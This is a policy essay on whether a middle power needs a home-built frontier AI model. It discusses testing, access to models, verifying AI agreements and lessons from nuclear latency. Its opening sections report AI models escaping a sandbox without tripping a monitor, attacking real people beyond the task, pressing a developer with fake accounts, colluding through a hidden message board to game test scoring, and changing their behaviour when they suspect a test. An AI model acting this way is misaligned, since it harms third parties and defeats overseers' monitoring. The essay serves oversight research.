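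The institute's most important recent finding is that several of the properties AI monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that watch an AI agent and try to stop it before it does harm. They work better when the agent writes its reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model had solved this way would take about six.

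In another test, the institute asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach). A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so customers would see a lower figure, but no outsider could have measured this with an ordinary account.

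The institute has also had an accident of its own. In July 2026 testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

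The institute's researchers then investigated why the model had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran a simulation of the situation. Mythos 5 often concluded, through faulty reasoning, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The institute did all this with a model it did not build, but it would have needed Anthropic's records to identify which part of training had produced the behaviour.

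### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The earlier figure for Mythos Preview was about 29% of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't give a rate of growth, but 96% is high enough to be a problem by itself.

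Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate b. If it suspects a test in a share q of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only (1 − q)b of them. If q is 0.96, a rate of 1% in testing would mean 25% in real use. This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Anthropic has a more relevant measure. Its researchers use tools that read the model's internal workings, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. With q at 0.43, a rate of 1% in testing would mean a little under 2% in use. cheema complains that Anthropic has hardly estimated how the awareness changes behaviour,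 or even in which direction.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would hide a fault, or it may behave worse. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as an excuse to attack them, so its suspicion may have made it look worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI and Anthropic still disagree about why newer models did better in the same kind of test. The newer models may be better trained or better at recognising tests.

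Owning a model would not solve this problem. Anthropic has the weights and every training record of Mythos 5.2 and still has the problem. A government with its own frontier model would face the same difficulty with that model and learn about Anthropic's only by analogy. Internal access to the model being tested does help. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accompany recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Testers could ask a developer to run the same experiment on a new model and give them the results.

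One advantage of owning a model is being able to compare how it behaves in tests with how it behaves in daily use. The Institute for Security and Technology wants control to depend less on pre-release testing and more on staged release, monitoring live systems and handling incidents well. But people in a middle power mostly use American and Chinese systems, so usage records from a national model would cover only a small part of the risk to them.

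### Access that Washington can withdraw

In September 2026 the institute lost early access to some leading AI models. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An American official gave the reason that "they're American companies". Anthropic had also restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Butcher.

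The ban lasted only a few weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. A smaller state might have waited much longer, and in June Britain itself had failed to win an exemption from the order that cut off two of Anthropic's models.

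The episode shows that access can end at short notice for reasons unrelated to the testers. But the institute would not have learned anything about Opus 5.5 from a British frontier model. Such a model could have helped only by giving Britain something to trade for access, not by making the institute better at testing.

Supporters of building have two better arguments. One is that skills decay. Companies change their training methods quickly and publish few details, so a researcher who left one three years ago may know methods it no longer uses. An institute that only tests models could slowly lose the ability to ask good questions. The other is that a careful builder could set an example. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and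 urged developers to design systems that people can still inspect. A careful builder could show that such a system also performs well, so rivals could no longer use poor performance as an excuse for not building one.

Both arguments support some training work at home, but neither shows that it must happen at the frontier. A research lab can train new models every year, keep its staff current with most methods, and try designs that are easier to inspect. Its results might not hold for much larger systems, but a company that doubted them could repeat the work at full size for a small part of its budget.

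Supporters also worry that testers depend on the companies they test. Their best example is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on 24 October. The lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in model credits, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In the same announcement, Narayan says that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

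The lab will detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) makes clear that it will not test the companies' models, so the companies' gift doesn't pay for their own inspection. The risk is indirect, because ministers who rely on the credits might prefer the AI Security Institute to be gentle in its reports. The institute has not been gentle so far. It published its investigation of Mythos 5 the day before the government announced the lab, and Anthropic still took part. This is weak reassurance, because the company had probably agreed its contribution earlier, and one case cannot show what would happen in a bitter dispute.

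A government that worries about this could pay for the credits itself. They would cost £200 million, which is more than the institute's latest funding increase but far less than any model good enough to replace them. The lab would then no longer be accepting a favour, though it would still depend on American supply. A home-built model that trailed the frontier would end that dependence too, but it would give the lab weaker tools against disease.

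### Rights, open weights and models with planted flaws

A legal right to test companies' models is the cheapest protection against companies withdrawing voluntary access. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand technical access to them and fine companies that refuse. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it gives no clear right to test models before release or models that companies keep for their own use, which often include developers' strongest systems.

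Britain has no such law. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan, the minister in charge of AI, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", although he later promised to legislate where necessary. He also argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright rules make it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the legal point, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a lawsuit. Even so, Narayan evidently does not think building a frontier model is a realistic alternative to better access.

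A legal right to access has a limit, which became clear in September. If Washington orders a company to withhold a model and London orders it to hand the model over, the company must disobey one of them, and it will probably side with its home government. The right works best when a company is merely reluctant. Writing down what testers get and when would also help, so that they don't have to renegotiate for every model.

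Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and the American government has tested Chinese models this way. In September 2025, its testing agency CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. CAISI does not build models, but it can compare foreign models with those of American companies and hire those companies' former staff. A middle power would find both harder to do, though British testers did similar work on Kimi K3. Neither agency can recover the full record of how a model was trained from its published weights.

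Researchers can also test auditing methods by training a small model to have a hidden fault, such as a secret goal, and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it can detect it. Because the researchers know about the fault, they can measure how good a method is, whereas nobody knows how many faults auditors miss in a commercial model.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated it. The three with access to the weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the team that could only question the model did not. Four teams are too few to estimate the size of the difference, but the result suggests that access to a model matters more than having built it, because none of the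 teams knew how the model had been trained. However, the team members were skilled researchers, so the result is little evidence of how well novices would do with the same access.

Planted flaws may not resemble the faults that arise naturally in very large models. Some behaviours have appeared only in the most capable systems, such as GPT-6 Astra's long calculations without written steps. The open-weight models that testers can study freely are some months behind the frontier, as a home-built follower would be, so neither would show these behaviours when they first appear. A home-built frontier model might, but the government would be spending $500 billion for an early look at one more system, when it could pay its institute to study several systems more closely.

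### Outsiders who found what the owners had missed

Investigating real incidents is the hardest test of whether outsiders can evaluate AI well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI and does not build frontier models, investigated and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another were using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. To investigate, METR needed records of what the agents had done and written, which only OpenAI held.

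Anthropic's inquiry allows a more direct comparison between owners and outsiders. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. It found a fourth only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

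Anthropic had the model, the records and the skill, but still overlooked an incident until it had to prepare evidence for someone else. An outside request can expose a problem even before the outsider reviews the evidence. No human staff could read 9.2 million transcripts, so government investigators will need capable AI to help them. New funding should ensure that they don't have to rely on the model under investigation. They could use a rival company's model, or an open-weight one on their own machines, and check a sample by hand.

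A government can test the remaining claim, about skill, before paying to build its own model. It could ask a research lab to plant flaws in a dozen models and give them to two teams with identical access, only one of which includes people who have run large training efforts. If the team with that experience finds many more of the flaws, the institute should hire more such people. Ten would cost $50 million to $80 million a year at the salaries Leicht expects for senior researchers. That is expensive for a testing institute but less than a thousandth of what a frontier project would spend in a year.

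## Testing whether checking an agreement needs a home-built model

Supporters of building also doubt that inspectors who have never run a large training effort would recognise a violation. No international agreement limits frontier AI yet, so nobody has carried out such inspections. But researchers have worked out what they would involve, and governments have decades of experience with the comparable job of inspecting nuclear material and weapons.

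### What inspectors would have to establish

An agreement might cap the compute used for one training run, ban some kinds of training, or require safety tests before a company offers a model to millions of people. These rules require much the same checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each state declare its large data centres and what it does with them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that the state has no other large data centres.

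A state that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors catch 90% of false declarations but only half of hidden data centres, catching more false declarations will hardly deter a careful cheat.

### Counting chips and finding buildings

Chips are the easiest input to count because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

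Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million unexplained. That is a third of the number Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. It would also be the largest possible hidden cluster, and any real one is probably far smaller, since many of these chips must belong to small firms that nobody has traced.

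Satellites can find large data centres. Researchers measure the size of these sites in H100s, an Nvidia chip. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too big for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A site of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container. Electricity records don't help much, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. These figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

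They expect this check to fail first as the number of chips needed for dangerous training falls. It depends on satellite analysts, customs officers and spies, and training a model wouldn't make any of them better at the job. So a national model would do little to strengthen the weakest part of the system.

### Looking inside a declared data centre

Training makes a building's power use rise and fall in a regular pattern, because thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, placed outside the chips, that detects this pattern, and tests it on sites that claimed only to be answering users' requests but were secretly training a model. The meter worked against many disguises and caught most long hidden runs within a day. It relies on the chips being synchronised, so a developer that could train without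 tight coordination might escape detection.

Inspectors also need to know how much computing took place. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the declared number of operations by the number one chip could do in an hour at a realistic efficiency, which gives the chip-hours that the declared work accounts for. Suppose a company declares a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that can each do at most 10¹⁵ a second, and the meters show 93 million chip-hours. If good engineers normally get 40% of a chip's maximum, the declared run accounts for only 69 million. The other 24 million would be enough to repeat the main Apertus run more than twice. But if the company's efficiency was 30%, the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours and the company is honest.

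The calculation is simple, but choosing between 30% and 40% efficiency is hard, because efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work and the machines. Published results narrow the range, and someone who has run a large cluster could narrow it further. This is the clearest case so far of inspectors needing a practitioner, though they need only one or two on the team, not a national industry.

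Records made by the chips themselves would be the most complete. A chip could sign a statement of the code it ran and the data it used, which its owner could not alter. But hardware security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, and a state under inspection would have years and a large budget to break its chips' security. Replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

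Other researchers would therefore put the checking equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of the declared work and compare the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) recommends putting simple checking devices in each data centre and running such tests in one data centre that both sides have verified, without exposing either side's secrets.

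Most of this equipment still needs years of development and testing by skilled attackers. Baker and colleagues think research experience in computer security will be especially useful, and that experience in machine learning and hardware will also be valuable. That makes sense because the main difficulty is designing equipment that a hostile government cannot fool.

### Witnesses and inspectors

Whistleblower programmes are the quickest check to set up. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate them as highly feasible within a year. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and any of them could have reported a violation. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects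 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A violator can respond by using a small, closely monitored team, which can get smaller as AI agents take over research.

Inspection also has precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site at short notice, and the inspected state can't refuse, but no state has ever requested such a visit. An AI treaty could include the same right, but governments might be just as reluctant to use it.

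| Check | What it mainly requires | Value of having trained large models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Factory and sales records, site visits | None |
| Finding hidden data centres | Satellites, electricity records, intelligence | Almost none |
| Detecting secret training from power use | Meters and signal analysis | Some |
| Adding up compute | Meters, and a fair estimate of efficiency | Considerable |
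| Rerunning declared work | Secure machines that both sides trust | Some |
| Reading code and data for banned methods | Access to confidential files | Essential |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Legal protection, money, good interviewers | Some, to follow up answers |

### What Norway learned by inspecting a pretend bomb

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to study how a state like Norway could check that one like Britain had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicated this because it forbids Britain to help Norway learn to make a bomb. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes how they avoided this problem by swapping roles in two exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009. Norwegians played the hosts from an invented nuclear power, the British played the inspectors, and the "bomb" contained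 radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

The two countries jointly designed a device called an information barrier, and each built one. It measured the radiation from a sealed container, compared it with what the hosts had declared, showed a green or red light, and then deleted the measurements. Because the inspectors saw only the light, they had to be sure nobody had tampered with the device, so the designers used ordinary components that inspectors could take away and examine.

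The hosts had other ways to protect their secrets. They took the inspectors' phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment, sent escorts, and read every page of the numbered notepads they had handed out. The inspectors put seals on doors and containers and glued glitter to each seal, so that a replacement would show a different pattern in photographs.

At the end, the inspectors were confident that they had followed the same object throughout, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had been revealed. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts. The most serious problem, which arms-control specialists call the initialisation problem, was that nothing proved the object had been a bomb to begin with.

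Norway played the inspector in a 2010 exercise at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. For security reasons, the hosts would not hand over building plans or explain how the containers were made. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments admit that the Norwegians left with an incomplete picture and could not judge how well their seals would work. The partners later tested the information barrier on real plutonium, but it remained a research tool. Even so, they concluded that inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons can enter sensitive sites without compromising national security.

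Norway's inexperience was probably not the main obstacle. The United States and Britain both build warheads, and a U.S. Department of Energy (2017) review of their joint work also found that the key was balancing protecting information against giving inspectors enough of it.

Other states without nuclear weapons have since joined this work. Norway, Sweden, Britain and America ran a joint exercise in October 2017, described in Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*. The US government and a charity launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) in 2014, and it has 28 participating countries. In an IPNDV exercise at Jülich in Germany in 2022, experts from 11 countries played hosts and inspectors. *10 at 10*, the European Leadership Network's review of the partnership's first decade, concludes that every state can contribute to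 some part of verification. These results all come from exercises, because no state has yet let such a partnership check the dismantlement of a real warhead.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has carried out inspections for decades. It recruits from across its membership, and nearly all its members lack nuclear weapons. Its inspectors mostly check that civilian uranium and plutonium stay where states say they are, which requires measurement and bookkeeping rather than knowledge of bomb design. After South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, the IAEA added weapons specialists to its inspection team because the case required their expertise.

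*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions. Much of the agency's strength comes from comparing states' declarations with inspectors' measurements and public sources. The AI equivalent of its stock lists would be a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, which would require an authority that can demand it. A database of public information about models and chips would need no government's permission, and a middle power could pay for one next year. The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, a weakness that better-trained inspectors would not fix.

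### The knowledge that weapons states kept

Supporters of building can fairly reply that Norway helped with everything except the hardest step. Inspectors who don't know what a real warhead looks like cannot confirm that an object is one, and the two governments left it unclear what role states without nuclear weapons could play in that step. Inspectors of AI systems could have the same problem, because they could track a set of files perfectly from one machine to another and still not know whether the program does what its owner claims.

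Developing a forbidden software method can take very few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Nobody could find every cluster of that size. But a violator that discovers a better method on a small cluster still needs thousands of chips to get the full benefit, and most of the world's large clusters would be under inspection. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the training code on declared clusters for new methods. This review is the best argument for practical skill, because it partly makes up for the hidden sites that satellites miss, and only someone who knows the field can tell a forbidden advance from a routine improvement.

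Developers can also disguise cheating in their code and data. Baker and colleagues describe programs that do pointless calculations to account for missing chip-hours, and training data that secretly contains finished results. Inspectors could make such tricks harder by requiring developers to divide their code into the standard steps of training, so that most steps are short enough to check. They could also have an AI read the rest and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher warns that the AI reviewer might miss things, be tricked or even sabotage the inspection. It would also be at a disadvantage against a developer with a better model. A follower model would have the same problem, since it would also be behind.

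AI expertise is easier for a government to hire than nuclear weapons expertise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty stops Norway from acquiring a bomb designer's knowledge, but no treaty stops it from hiring a former OpenAI engineer, who must keep the old employer's secrets but can use general skills. However, AI skills go out of date faster than nuclear ones, for engineers as well as evaluators.

### Hired staff, a lab or a model

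As with evaluation, the cheapest way to fill the gap is to hire people from frontier companies and replace them regularly. A dozen would cost less than $100 million a year. But an engineer from Google who inspects OpenAI might carry ideas back to Google, and one from OpenAI might go easy on old friends. Mixed teams and tests that return only a pass or a fail would help. The hosts in the Norwegian exercise asked for each inspector's CV before the visit, and AI companies would do the same.

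A research lab would also give the hired engineers somewhere to practise between inspections. One team could try to hide a forbidden training run on a public supercomputer while another tried to find it, and then they could swap roles, as the British and Norwegians did. Isambard-AI is large enough for a realistic trial. This practice would probably close most of the gap, but faults and efficiency on a cluster of several hundred thousand chips may differ from anything a lab can reproduce.

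A follower model would teach engineers to manage a longer and larger effort, but it would cost billions and still be small beside the sites that matter most in an agreement. A frontier project would teach them everything they need, but it would make them unwelcome as inspectors, because companies will worry that inspectors from a competing state want to copy what they see. Rivals can still inspect each other, as America and the Soviet Union did with their weapons, but each of them got to look inside the other's bases in return. Baker and colleagues note that a third party may find it easier to convince the hosts that it has not come to steal or sabotage. A middle power without a frontier company could be that third party.

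Washington and Beijing might prefer to inspect each other rather than involve a third party, and a smaller country could rely on each of them to expose the other's cheating. That would work for violations that give one side an advantage, but less well if both wanted to ignore a rule that protected everyone else. Other countries would then want their own inspectors.

Governments that want that option have to develop the tools before a treaty exists, and so far very little money has gone into them. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one of the main kinds of hardware for checking agreements, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Any middle power could spend several times as much without training a model.

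## Estimating bargaining power from the record of nuclear latency

Inspections require an agreement, and supporters of building argue that a state without its own AI will have little influence over whether Washington and Beijing sign one. They say governments listen to countries that can build. The least demanding version of this argument is that a country needn't finish a frontier project, because others will take it seriously once they know it could finish one.

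No middle power has come close enough to the AI frontier to test how much bargaining power this brings, but nuclear technology offers a long record. Nuclear latency is the ability to make nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having made them. Dozens of countries have had it, and political scientists disagree about how much leverage it gave them.

### Getting close to a bomb, and stopping

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and obtaining the material is the hardest part of making one. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it through thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises that share slightly. Most power stations need uranium that is 3% to 5% U-235, and a weapon needs about 90%. Uranium at 5% has already had about two-thirds of the enrichment work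 that a weapon requires, and uranium at 20% has had about nine-tenths. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium.

Uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing plants can both make fuel for power stations, so a country can run one legally and still be close to a bomb. Building one is slow. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, puts the average time to produce significant quantities of bomb material at ten years. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges, and only seven have succeeded. Iran's effort took 21 years to produce a large plant.

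Going on to build a bomb is expensive and risky. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. Nearly every other state has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make a bomb, and a state that breaks this promise risks sanctions, the loss of its allies and a neighbour building a bomb in response. Many leaders also think that being able to build a bomb already gives them part of what having one would. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, as saying "if you're really smart, you don't need to develop a weapon". Officials in Brazil, Japan and Spain have expressed similar views, the Brazilians in a secret document from 1978.

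Fuhrmann describes three ways to use latency. A state can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, threaten to build one and use it, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one. A government that hopes to influence the AI race would mostly use the first. It would threaten to build its own frontier system unless the leading countries keep supplying it, or unless they take the dangers more seriously.

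### How latent states have fared

Researchers first had to work out which states were latent. Earlier counts ran from 34 to 69 because they relied on loose indicators such as steel output and the number of physicists. One such index gave Colombia and Peru its top score for 2001, though neither could make bomb material. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, criticised these measures for exaggerating how many states could build a bomb quickly. Claims that a country is "AI-capable" deserve the same suspicion when they rest on counts of graduates and start-ups.

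Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, which he began with Benjamin Tkach, counts enrichment and reprocessing plants. They checked all 69 countries that had ever run a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. Their first version listed 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Later work raised the totals to about 250 plants in 33 countries, while only ten countries have built nuclear weapons.

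Fuhrmann and Tkach asked whether other states started fewer disputes with nuclear-latent states. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark asked a similar question about different outcomes and concluded that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann's later work separates restrained programmes, which keep the option of building a bomb, from programmes racing to build one.

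| Analysis | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Pairs of states in each year from 1945 to 2000 | A latent state was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Latency against violent disputes and American sanctions | No clear fall in violent disputes, and more sanctions |
| Fuhrmann, restrained programmes | Pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 | Rivals' votes at the United Nations became 8–12% more alike, for at least six years |
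| Fuhrmann, racing programmes | The same pairs | Votes became 10–32% less alike |

A 40% reduction would only cut a yearly risk of 5% to about 3%, and the finding is a correlation. Countries that can run an enrichment plant tend to be rich and well connected, and the statistical controls may not capture everything else that discourages attacks on them. Part of the disagreement with Mehta and Whitlark comes from definitions, since threats and shows of force count as disputes in one study, while the other covers only violence.

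Fuhrmann's voting study has a stronger design. It compares how a pair of rivals changed after one of them became latent with how similar pairs changed over the same years. The result is still open to doubt, since a state may have shown restraint because it was already getting on better with its rival. Fuhrmann also admits that he could code only what a state was doing, whereas deterrence depends on what others believe it is doing, and officials in one country often disagree about that. He therefore relies more on case studies than on the statistics, and his theory predicts that the benefits will be "small and inconsistently obtained".

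The same research found that the number of US troops in allied countries eventually rose after those countries became able to make bomb material. Fuhrmann thinks Washington was trying to reassure allies that might otherwise build a bomb. But allies with dangerous neighbours have reason to seek both latency and US troops, so one may not have caused the other.

### Too little and too much

Most of this research concerns deterrence, which means keeping others from doing something. A safety-minded government would usually also want powerful states to accept inspections or slow down, and getting others to change course is harder. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied countries that used the possibility of a bomb to win concessions from Washington. He found that nobody believes the threat if a country is far from a bomb, but a country very close to one has trouble convincing others that it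 will stop if it gets what it wants. Volpe puts the best bargaining position in between, at about the point where a country can make bomb material.

Let t be the chance that a country builds if the other side refuses its demand, r the chance that it builds anyway after the other side agrees, and H the harm the other side expects from a new builder. Agreeing is then worth (t − r) × H to the other side. The values below are made up for illustration.

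| Position | t | r | Value of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a bomb | 10% | 0% | 10% of H |
| Able to make the material | 60% | 10% | 50% of H |
| Almost finished | 95% | 70% | 25% of H |

More nuclear capability makes a state's threat to build weapons stronger, but beyond some point it weakens the state's promise not to build them more than it strengthens the threat. Even at the best level of capability, what the state demands must be worth less to the other side than the harm the other side avoids by agreeing. Volpe (2023) reports in *Leveraging Latency* that some states won concessions from superpowers over seven decades while many others failed.

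### Countries that tried it, and one that gave it up

Japan is the usual example of a state that bargained successfully with nuclear latency. In the late 1960s Tokyo wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had held since 1945. Volpe reports that Japanese officials applied pressure by threatening to keep their civil nuclear programme free of restrictions. Washington returned the islands in 1972, and Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. It is hard to say how much the threat mattered, because Washington also feared losing its bases if protests in Okinawa grew. Japan has stayed close to a bomb ever since. The political scientist Vipin Narang, whom Shellenberger interviewed in *How Nations Go Nuclear*, thinks it would need three to six months to make one.

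West Germany bargained before it had much capacity to produce bomb material. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but its industry was strong enough to worry other countries. In the 1960s it sought a share in a NATO nuclear fleet and instead got a seat on a new NATO committee for nuclear planning. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 after obtaining assurances about its civil nuclear industry. It then developed enrichment jointly with Britain and the Netherlands under a 1970 treaty. Joint ownership helped to reassure others because West Germany's partners could see what it was doing. Fuhrmann calls their alliances with the United States a major reason why neither West Germany nor Japan built a bomb.

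South Korea shows the danger of trying to acquire the capability in plain view of an ally that opposes it. Washington withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and Seoul feared more would follow. It then tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which Volpe interprets as an attempt to prevent further withdrawals. The American ambassador advised Washington to make clear that the whole security relationship was at stake, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in 1976. The next year President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops anyway, although he shelved the plan in 1979. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, so Washington could threaten Seoul with far more than Seoul could threaten in return.

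That is close to the position of a middle power that wants to build frontier AI with American chips, rented American AI agents and American military protection. Iran and North Korea could defy Washington in part because they had little left to lose.

Sweden came close to building a nuclear bomb but gave up the effort. In 1958 the CIA judged that France, Canada and Sweden were the only countries without nuclear weapons that could have one within five years. Narang says Sweden sought nuclear power largely to keep the option of building a bomb. But the Swedish armed forces worried that a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships, much of the governing party opposed it, and many officials expected American protection in a war anyway. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research soon afterwards.

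Sweden won no great concession for giving up its option to build nuclear weapons. Its later influence came from its work on disarmament and test monitoring. Swedish diplomats were prominent in disarmament talks throughout the 1960s and 1970s, and Swedish scientists chaired the international group that, from 1976, worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests from their seismic waves. States that would have resented a Swedish bomb were happy to let Swedes design the monitoring. Technical knowledge from the weapons programme probably helped, but countries without one, such as Norway, also did well in this field.

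### Iran up to 2026

Iran has tested latency harder than any other country. Iranian exiles revealed its secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006 (ThePrint). Iran kept enriching uranium, and for a time it gained from doing so. American officials had long insisted that it stop, but the 2015 nuclear deal let it continue at a low level and lifted many sanctions in return. The deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb (Brewer 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril*).

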